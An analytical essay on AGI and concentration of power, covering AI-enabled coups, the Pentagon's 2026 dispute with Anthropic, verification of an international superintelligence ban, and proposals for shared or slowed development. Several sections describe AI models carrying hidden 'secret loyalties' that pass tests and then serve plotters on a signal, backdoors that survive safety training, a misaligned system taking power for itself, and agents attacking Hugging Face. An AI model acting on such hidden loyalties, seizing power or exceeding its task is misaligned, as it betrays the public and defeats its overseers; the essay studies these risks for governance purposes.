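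Much of this would happen in the open. Legislators could see the contracts and the shrinking payroll, and ask whether a military system would refuse an illegal order. But every step may have a good reason behind it. Robots keep soldiers out of danger, and software is cheaper than clerks.

A commenter on the LessWrong version of *AI-enabled coups* points out that plotters would have to trust AI to seize power for them when they had few people left to control it. A misaligned system could then take power for itself. This danger might deter a careful plotter, but an overconfident one would put everyone else at risk too.

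### Loyalties nobody can see

A secret loyalty is an AI system's hidden disposition to serve one person or group against the system's official purpose. A military robot with such a loyalty could pass every test and then side with coup plotters when they gave a signal.

Only people who control training could build a secret loyalty into a model. They might be a company's leaders or a few senior engineers inside a project, and a president who wanted such a model would have to recruit them. As AI takes over more of the research, fewer humans will see how developers train each model. A disloyal model could also pass its loyalty on to the successors it helps build.

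Hadshar and Davidson expect that a merged project could hide a secret loyalty more easily. With several developers, a government could at least ask one company to examine another's model.

Training records, whistleblowers and audits might reveal a model's secret loyalty. In 2025 Anthropic tested such an audit by training a model with a hidden aim and asking four teams to find it. The three teams that could study the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which had only the access a customer has, failed. The result is encouraging for audits with full access, but the aim was not loyalty to a person, and a real plotter would probably work harder to remove the evidence. Developers also cannot count on removing a loyalty they have failed to find. In 2024 Anthropic's researchers planted a hidden behaviour in a model, and ordinary safety training did not remove it.

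### Keeping the best system for a few

Senior people in a project or a government could also keep its most capable AI for themselves. They could use thousands of copies to plan strategy, break into opponents' computers, write propaganda or design weapons, while everyone else had only older models. Davidson and colleagues imagine such a group gaining power gradually until it could stage a coup.

At present this advantage would not last long, because the leading American developers are only a month or two apart. A merged project would have no such rivals, so it would not need to sell its best system to compete. Hadshar and Davidson point out that its closer ties to the president would also give it access to the state's other resources.

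The measures that protect a model from thieves and criminals make exclusive access more likely. They also reduce the number of people who know what the model can do or what their colleagues use it for, and therefore the number of potential whistleblowers.

A list of everyone who can use unreleased models would help to expose an attempt to take control of the state with the leading system, as would records of what the project's chips are used for. Cloud companies own most of the chips that OpenAI and Anthropic use, so they can see how much computing power a developer uses, though not necessarily why. If a government project had its own data centres, no outside company would have even this information.

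### Power without a coup

A project could also gain enormous power without breaking any law. If most companies, hospitals and ministries relied on one supplier of AI, a government would hesitate to prosecute or strictly regulate that supplier. Elon Musk had a smaller version of this power in 2022, when he refused Ukraine's request to extend his Starlink satellite service to Crimea for an attack on Russia's fleet.

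Influence over opinion would be harder to prove than a coup. Hundreds of millions of people might ask the same assistant about an election, and lawmakers might ask it to draft their bills. The assistant's owner could bias its answers slightly each time. A coup forces soldiers and judges to choose a side on a particular day, but this influence might never give them an occasion to resist.

Other countries have the least protection. A leading country that outgrew the rest of the world could set terms for its allies as well as its enemies, and foreigners cannot vote its government out. The limits that American developers place on military use also mostly protect Americans. Anthropic's terms for the US military forbade mass surveillance of Americans but allowed the military to analyze foreign intelligence and do some intelligence collection. Citizens of allied countries might reasonably doubt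 that a trusted American project would use its power well on their behalf.

### Foreign domination or dictatorship at home

Supporters of a national project can point to nuclear weapons as a precedent. The US Army handed its bombs and laboratories over to a civilian commission in January 1947, and no general has used nuclear weapons to take over the country. General Douglas MacArthur accepted his dismissal when Truman removed him in 1951 for publicly challenging the president's policy in Korea.

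This record shows that a democracy can control a terrible weapon for decades. But nuclear warheads are of little use to someone who wants to rule their own country, because they can't be used to patrol streets, read people's messages or run a ministry. Civilian control also restrains generals more than presidents. An American president can order a nuclear launch without anyone else's approval, but needs people to carry it out.

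Keeping AGI development split among several companies would not guarantee safety either. One could pull far ahead during an intelligence explosion, or a few could agree not to compete. A founder who holds most of a company's votes faces no elections and can be harder to remove than a president. Hadshar and Davidson accept that merging the projects adds less danger if power would become concentrated anyway.

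The most serious argument for taking the risk is that a hostile dictatorship might otherwise win. Hadshar and Davidson ask which is preferable: a world where the United States is more likely to beat China but also more likely to slide into dictatorship, or one where both are less likely. Their question has a simple form. A merger is worthwhile on these grounds if

(fall in the chance of foreign domination) × (how bad it is) > (rise in the chance of domestic dictatorship) × (how bad it is)

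If a merger cuts the chance of Chinese domination from 10% to 7% but raises the chance of an American dictatorship from 2% to 6%, it is worthwhile only if Chinese domination would be more than 1.3 times as bad as an American dictatorship. If China responds by speeding up, so that the chance of Chinese domination falls only to 9%, Chinese domination would have to be more than four times as bad. Nobody knows the real percentages, but Hadshar and Davidson expect China to respond this way, which would leave little of the merger's benefit.

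Foreign domination may be worse than a takeover by an American president. China's rulers already govern without competitive elections or independent courts, while a president would have to overcome both, and some of his own supporters might resist. But domination by China is less likely than many supporters of racing assume, because the United States could answer an attack with nuclear weapons. Those weapons offer no protection against the president who commands them, so he might be able to subdue Congress with an AI lead too small to subdue a nuclear power.

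A race leaves less time for safeguards, so people who fear a Chinese victory and people who fear an American dictator could both want them in place early.

### The Pentagon against Anthropic

In 2026 the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, fought Anthropic over who decides what a military AI may do. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, under terms that banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the department asked Anthropic in autumn 2025 to permit "all lawful uses" instead, and Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that existing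 law had not anticipated how much AI could do with surveillance.

At a meeting on 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply it without the restrictions. If the company refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, a category meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to comply. The threats conflicted, since they implied that the company was both dangerous and indispensable. Anthropic refused. Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth told military contractors to stop doing business with it.

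Anthropic's power over military operations was modest, though Hegseth accused it of trying to "seize veto power" over them. The two bans were only contract terms. Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude, so it might never have found out if the department had secretly broken the contract. It also had no technical means of enforcing the bans, and could not alter or shut down a model it had delivered.

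Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two laws. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled in California that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its criticism, though the department remained free to choose another supplier. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the department under the other law, as reported in ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

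The majority did not doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but ruled that the label depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). It found that the department had reasonable grounds to fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse work the department considered necessary. At the May hearing, one of the two majority judges had called AI "a fundamental black box", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. That description fits every supplier's models, so it cannot explain why the department singled out Anthropic.

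The same court had refused to suspend the label in April. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military supplies during a war. A government racing to build AGI could claim similar urgency for years.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

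Competition gave both sides alternatives. The department had other suppliers, so Anthropic's refusal could not stop it. By September it was about to move all its classified AI work away from Anthropic (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Anthropic had other customers, which helped it survive the ban and pay for the lawsuits that put the officials' emails on the public record.

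OpenAI says its contracts with the department rule out mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If those limits are real, the department agreed to much of what it had punished another company for demanding. Amodei told his staff in February that the safeguards OpenAI had reportedly agreed with the department were "safety theater", though he was criticising a competitor.

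Hegseth had a fair point about company power, since nobody elected Amodei. If one private company supplied all the country's AGI, it could restrict what the armed forces were able to do by refusing their requests. But if the government owned the only project, no outside supplier could refuse it. Congress could set limits on military use itself, and OpenAI says it supports legislation on the riskiest uses.

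### Who would enforce the safeguards

Davidson and colleagues want developers to set rules against misuse, audit their models for secret loyalties and share their best systems with several parties. These safeguards are useful only if someone can still impose them on a project that has become powerful.

Published rules for a model's behaviour let outsiders compare what it does with what its developer promised. But outsiders can test only the versions they can use, and the government may have a different one. Some of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's requests failed in 2025 because its staff were using the commercial Claude rather than the version for national security customers, which has fewer restrictions.

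Rules that a developer trains into a model at least stay with it on a classified network, where the developer can see nothing. But the appeals court's ruling makes such rules riskier for the company. A rule that a model must never help anyone seize power is also a restriction built into its design, so officials who considered an order lawful might treat the model's refusal as a supply chain risk.

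Seventeen former national security officials warned in a filing that no company can promise safe products "if any safeguard DOD dislikes invites a supply-chain risk designation" (quoted in MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). Anthropic has also argued that American companies now risk punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*).

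Audits for hidden loyalties need access to the weights and training records, so the project has to cooperate or a government has to force it to. The Defense Department and outside cloud providers already test each new Claude model before military use, without supervision from Anthropic. These tests protect the department from a disloyal supplier, but they don't protect the public from a president who wants the model to have a hidden loyalty. That would require auditors who answer to someone other than the president, such as Congress.

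Giving Congress and the courts the same AI as the president would help them detect and respond to a plot. In August 2025 Anthropic and the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for the federal government, announced a deal to supply Claude to all three branches of government. But the GSA is part of the executive branch, and after Trump's order it suspended Anthropic's models on USAi, its AI service for federal agencies. Congress and the courts would be safer with their own contracts, budgets and computers.

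Under divided authority, several people would have to approve retraining the leading model or giving it a very large secret task. They would be a strong check if they answered to different institutions, but a weak one if the president could dismiss them all. Congress could give them fixed terms, but a president who expected to control the army might ignore the law.

Embedded outside evaluators see daily work, but Anthropic and OpenAI admitted them voluntarily and could ask them to leave. The outside audits in the White House accord of September 2026 are also voluntary. In a classified project, the government could silence evaluators by withdrawing their security clearances. Evaluators would need a legal right to report to Congress, and preferably to the public.

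Hadshar and Davidson point out that the leaders of a single project could reverse the checks on it, since these would be a matter of policy, while a company that stops selling its best models loses business to its competitors. A government that merges the projects anyway would therefore do well to leave some power outside the new one from the start, because it will be too late to add these checks once the project no longer needs anyone's cooperation. It could, for example, keep a second supplier and leave some of the chips under other people's control.

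## What could replace a race

Checks on a single American project would protect Americans from their own government, but they wouldn't end the race with China. Critics of racing therefore need to offer an alternative. Their proposals range from a worldwide ban on superintelligence to a hotline for reporting accidents. One way to compare them is by what would happen if somebody cheated.

### A ban, and how to check it

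In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a *Statement on Superintelligence*, calling for a ban on building superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can do so safely and keep the system under control, and until the public strongly supports it. Its signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI. According to Roussel and colleagues, the institute's polling found that 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence before it is demonstrably safe and controllable.

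Critics mostly doubt that such a ban could work. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, warned that a ban by the United States alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China". Supporters can agree, since they want both countries to stop. But each country would then need a way to verify that the other had stopped.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) focuses on chips. Developers also need data and algorithms, but chips are the easiest of the three to control because they are physical objects. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) suggests giving each AI chip a unique identifier and inspecting both data centres and chip factories. Its model is the arms treaties under which inspectors counted the warheads on missiles. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says that within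 two years both sides could jointly monitor the gates of data centres, using ordinary fences and cameras.

| What to check | How | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Identifiers, factory inspections, jointly watched gates | Older chips, and gaming chips that are nearly as powerful |
| Data centres | Satellites, spies, visits to declared sites | Developers may be able to train across many small sites |
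| Power use | Comparing electricity use with the number of declared chips | Old and new chips in one building use different amounts |
| Training runs | Records and cryptographic checks | The necessary equipment is not yet in place |

Training runs are the hardest to check, because a country has to show what its chips computed without giving away military or commercial secrets. Harack and colleagues propose the following procedure:

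1. Both sides inspect the hardware in a data centre and then monitor it, so that nobody can secretly add or replace equipment.
2. During a computation, the chips or special devices on the network produce "cryptographic commitments" to the code and data. These are short strings that reveal nothing about the data, but the owner cannot later pass off different data as the original.
3. The owner sends the real code and data, encrypted, to a neutral data centre that both sides built and guard together.
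4. A program there confirms that the data match the strings, checks whether the computation followed the rules, and reports only the result.

Some leading AI chips already have features that could produce the strings. Network devices might take only months to design and build, though nobody knows how hard it would be to install them everywhere. Adding new features to the chips would take years, and a rival might not trust those features, because nobody can examine the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it.

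### What nobody can verify yet

Harack and colleagues rate several kinds of agreement by how well countries could verify them now and after five years of serious effort.

| Agreement | Now | After five years |
|---|---|---|
| Pool resources for an international goal | Yes | Yes |
| Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | The same |
| Detect and respond to AI emergencies | No | Maybe |
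| Regulate computing in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

Countries could not reliably verify a ban on superintelligence today, because it would depend on regulating computing in data centres. Baker (2025) proposes six layers of checks in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, but says researchers must make significant progress before states can verify compliance with confidence. If AGI arrives in 2027 or 2028, a five-year programme will finish too late.

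Limits on weapons remain hard to verify because weapons move around and armies won't let a rival study them. Harack and colleagues think robust agreements about building cyberweapons are infeasible, since a state can develop and store the weapons in secret. This gap is serious because hacking is the most likely source of a sudden military advantage from AI. A ban on superintelligence would leave countries free to use the hacking systems they already have.

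### Telling a superintelligence project from a business

Inspections to verify a treaty can also expose a country's secrets, which is one reason arms treaties are rare. Katzke and Futerman argue that treaties work best when a weapon is easy to tell apart from civilian technology and the economy does not depend on it. AI in general meets neither condition, and they concede that trying to control all of it would probably fail. They think a superintelligence project is different because it would need the very largest data centres, which satellites can see, and because the economy cannot depend on a system that does not exist yet. A country could also keep its training centres separate from the computers that run its military AI, so that inspectors would learn less about its armed forces.

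This distinction was easier to defend in 2024, when Katzke and Futerman wrote. The companies closest to superintelligence now sell nearly every model they train. The general training that made Claude Mythos Preview good at hacking may also produce a model that can automate AI research. Inspectors could measure the size of a training run but could not easily tell whether the developer wanted a better programming assistant or a step towards superintelligence, so they would have to limit all very large runs, including those for commercial products.

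Katzke and Futerman also admit that control gets harder if developers can split training among many sites or need much less computing power. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume both, so their plan has to cover small data centres as well as large ones.

### If a country breaks the ban

Inspectors don't need to see everything if they can limit how many chips a cheater can hide, because the same training run takes longer on fewer chips and they have more time to find it. Suppose, for illustration, that they have a 10% chance each month of finding a secret project. A forbidden training run that takes three months on 100,000 chips has a 73% chance of finishing undetected. If the cheater can hide only 10,000 chips, the same run takes 30 months, and its chance of finishing undetected falls to 4%. But if better algorithms later cut the computing it needs to a tenth, the run takes three months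 again and the chance returns to 73%. For as long as the ban lasted, inspectors would have to keep getting better at finding projects, or the limits would have to keep getting stricter.

In 1988, US Secretary of State George Shultz defended a missile treaty by testifying that there is "no such thing as absolute, 100 percent verification". The treaty still worked for decades. But cheating on missile numbers would have brought only a slight advantage at first, while a country that secretly built superintelligence might gain a decisive one before anyone could respond.

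A country that discovers the other is cheating can restart its own work if it has kept its chips and researchers. The United States has many more chips, so it might soon catch up if China cheated, but China would find it much harder to catch up if the United States did. China therefore has good reason to want strict inspections, even though the country that is behind usually has more to gain by cheating.

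Katzke and Futerman hope that the fear of a renewed race, and of the war it might cause, would be enough to enforce a ban. Yudkowsky wanted a stronger threat. In a 2023 TIME article that they quote, he wrote that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. This threat might stop a small country, but against China or the United States it would have the same problems as any other threat to sabotage a nuclear power.

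### A project that several countries share

Governments could also build AGI together. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by the philosopher William MacAskill, gives an unusually specific proposal modelled on Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first worldwide network of communications satellites.

The founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea. The last four are there because advanced chips depend on their industries. Other countries, including China, could buy shares and join. Taiwan would not be a founder, because MacAskill thinks leaving it out would make China more likely to take part.

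Member countries would stop training frontier models outside the project. The draft treaty would require anyone in a member country to get permission for a training run of more than 10²⁷ operations, roughly 50 times what was used to train GPT-4, and to show that the model won't be able to automate much of AI research. The project would hire one or more companies to build AGI and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than they would otherwise attempt. MacAskill wants the project to be far enough ahead to pause for months during an intelligence explosion.

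The United States would have 52% of the shares, and the other founders would split 15%. Another 10% would go to countries that keep the rules, and countries, companies and individuals could buy the remaining 23%. Since votes would be proportional to shares, the United States could decide most questions alone. Major decisions, such as what values to give the AI or when to release it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine).

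The rule about founders could become the only check on the United States, because companies would get no votes. If companies bought the whole 23% and the other votes counted in proportion, the American share of the vote would rise to 52/77, or about 68%. The United States would then have a two-thirds majority by itself, but it would still need to persuade five other founders.

MacAskill proposes further protections in case the United States tries to take over. Half of the data centres would be in other founding countries, and the leaders of every founder could shut down the project's data centres with kill switches. The project would also encrypt the model weights and divide the key so that nobody could unlock them without six founders. But a model's weights must be unlocked for it to run, and half of the chips would be in the United States. In the footnotes to Forethought's *An international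 project to develop AGI*, MacAskill admits that the United States might not accept the switches, and mentions an alternative in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy its own.

Countries outside the project that stopped training frontier models would get cheap access to some of its AI, the right to trade in AI products, a share of the profits and a promise that the project would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. A country that cheated would lose all of this. That is a heavy penalty for most countries, but a government that expected superintelligence to bring world domination might cheat anyway.

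If the project worked as planned, it would also be the largest concentration of power of all. A merged American project would at least have Chinese competitors, while this one would aim to have none. MacAskill lists concentrated power as a drawback compared with regulated private companies, but argues that a coalition is less likely than a single country to become a dictatorship, because each member would fear the others and insist on checks. This is less reassuring for people outside the nine founding countries, which have only about 9% of the world's population and could agree among themselves at others' expense.

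MacAskill tentatively prefers this project to the feasible alternatives. He has become "more hesitant" since first writing the proposal, partly because he now thinks an intelligence explosion might be fairly mild.

### Smaller steps

Domestic safety rules don't depend on a rival's honesty. If China ignores similar rules, the United States loses some of its lead, but American companies are still safer. A regulator can punish a company that breaks the law. The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is much weaker because it is voluntary. A company that broke its promise to hire an outside auditor would mainly risk its reputation and the government's goodwill.

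In July 2026, AI company employees published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking for government support for tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* relays their request and argues that verification would let the US and China slow down without naively trusting each other.

Cheating on an agreed slowdown need not be disastrous. If both countries promise to work at half speed and one secretly works at full speed for six months, it gains three months of ordinary progress. The other country can then speed up again, although during an intelligence explosion a three-month lead might be too much.

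The two governments have started with less than that. After Xi's visit to Washington in September, they announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements, in which the White House calls the arrangement the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and China's State Council calls it the "AI Dialogue". China's foreign ministry said it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, but did not adopt it.

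The announcement did not specify which incidents the countries would report or what they would tell each other, as the Greek outlet InfoCom pointed out. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology consultant Paul Triolo suggests one trigger might be an AI agent that breaks into computers in either country. Each government would first have to require its own companies to report such incidents. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution distinguishes accidents from deliberate attacks, and thinks news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders.

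A hotline can work despite some cheating, because neither country gives up weapons or research to have one. A government could still lie and call an attack an accident. It might also not know the truth, just as OpenAI at first did not know about its agents' attack on Hugging Face. A hotline would not slow the race, but it would be most useful in that kind of crisis, when a quick admission could stop the other country from retaliating.

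In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) reported that the dialogue would meet by November. China mentioned no specific safety mechanism in its account of that month's APEC summit.

### The offer of 1946

The United States has tried before to put a revolutionary weapon under international control. In March 1946 a group that included Oppenheimer proposed an international authority to run the world's uranium mines and its most dangerous atomic plants. The group expected that somebody might cheat, so it wanted the plants spread among many countries. If one government seized the plants on its territory, the others would be warned and would have plants of their own.

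Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had chosen as his negotiator, presented a tougher version to the United Nations on 14 June, adding punishments that no member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only once the controls were working. Five days later, the Soviet diplomat Andrei Gromyko proposed a ban first and controls afterwards.

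Each plan required the other side to take the first risk. Under Baruch's, the Soviet Union would have admitted inspectors and given up its programme while the United States still had bombs. Under Gromyko's, the United States would have destroyed its bombs before anyone could check what the Soviets were building. Stalin had already ordered a full-scale effort to build a bomb, and the United States tested two of its own at Bikini Atoll in July, during the talks. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan failed because it could not work without Soviet participation.

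Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe studied this history in 2021 for lessons about other powerful technologies. They conclude that radical plans for international control can win wide support when people are frightened enough, but that the support may be shallow or cynical. They also warn that secrecy may do harm, and that governments are more likely to muddle through than to follow a clear strategy.

Rendall and colleagues expect an international AI monopoly to meet some of the same obstacles. MacAskill's project might look even worse to Beijing than Baruch's plan did to Moscow, because the United States alone would have most of the votes. With a verified limit, the two countries could avoid the problem of who goes first by each opening a few data centres at a time to inspection and stopping if the other did not do the same.

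### Talking from a position of strength

A supporter of racing can accept the need for an agreement but want, as Aschenbrenner did, to get further ahead before negotiating one. According to VOA, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, and that this complicates talks. If so, a larger American lead might make an agreement easier.

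The best historical evidence for this view is the treaty that Shultz defended. The Soviet Union had aimed hundreds of medium-range missiles at Western Europe, and NATO decided to deploy its own unless Moscow agreed to limits. When the American missiles began to arrive in November 1983, the Soviets walked out of the talks. They returned in 1985, and in December 1987 the two countries agreed to destroy all their land-based medium-range missiles. The American weapons gave Moscow a reason to bargain, but Mikhail Gorbachev's rise to power also mattered. Harack and colleagues also credit new ways of verifying missile agreements.

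The Baruch Plan is evidence against the idea that a lead makes it easier to negotiate an agreement. In 1946, when the United States had the world's only atomic bombs, it proposed international control of atomic energy and could not get an agreement. The first treaty limiting long-range missiles came in 1972, after the Soviet Union had caught up. A large lead may get in the way because the country behind may fear that an agreement would keep it there, while the leader may see no reason to offer much.

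Waiting is also riskier with AI than it was with missiles. The missiles of 1983 could stay in their bases while diplomats negotiated for four years. The American lead in AI is well under a year, and the United States would have to keep working towards the systems that are hardest to control and most likely to frighten China in order to extend it. The United States already has far more computing power than China and controls many of the chips that Chinese companies want. It could offer some of those chips now in return for inspections, but the administration has just tightened its rules on them and seems unlikely to do so.
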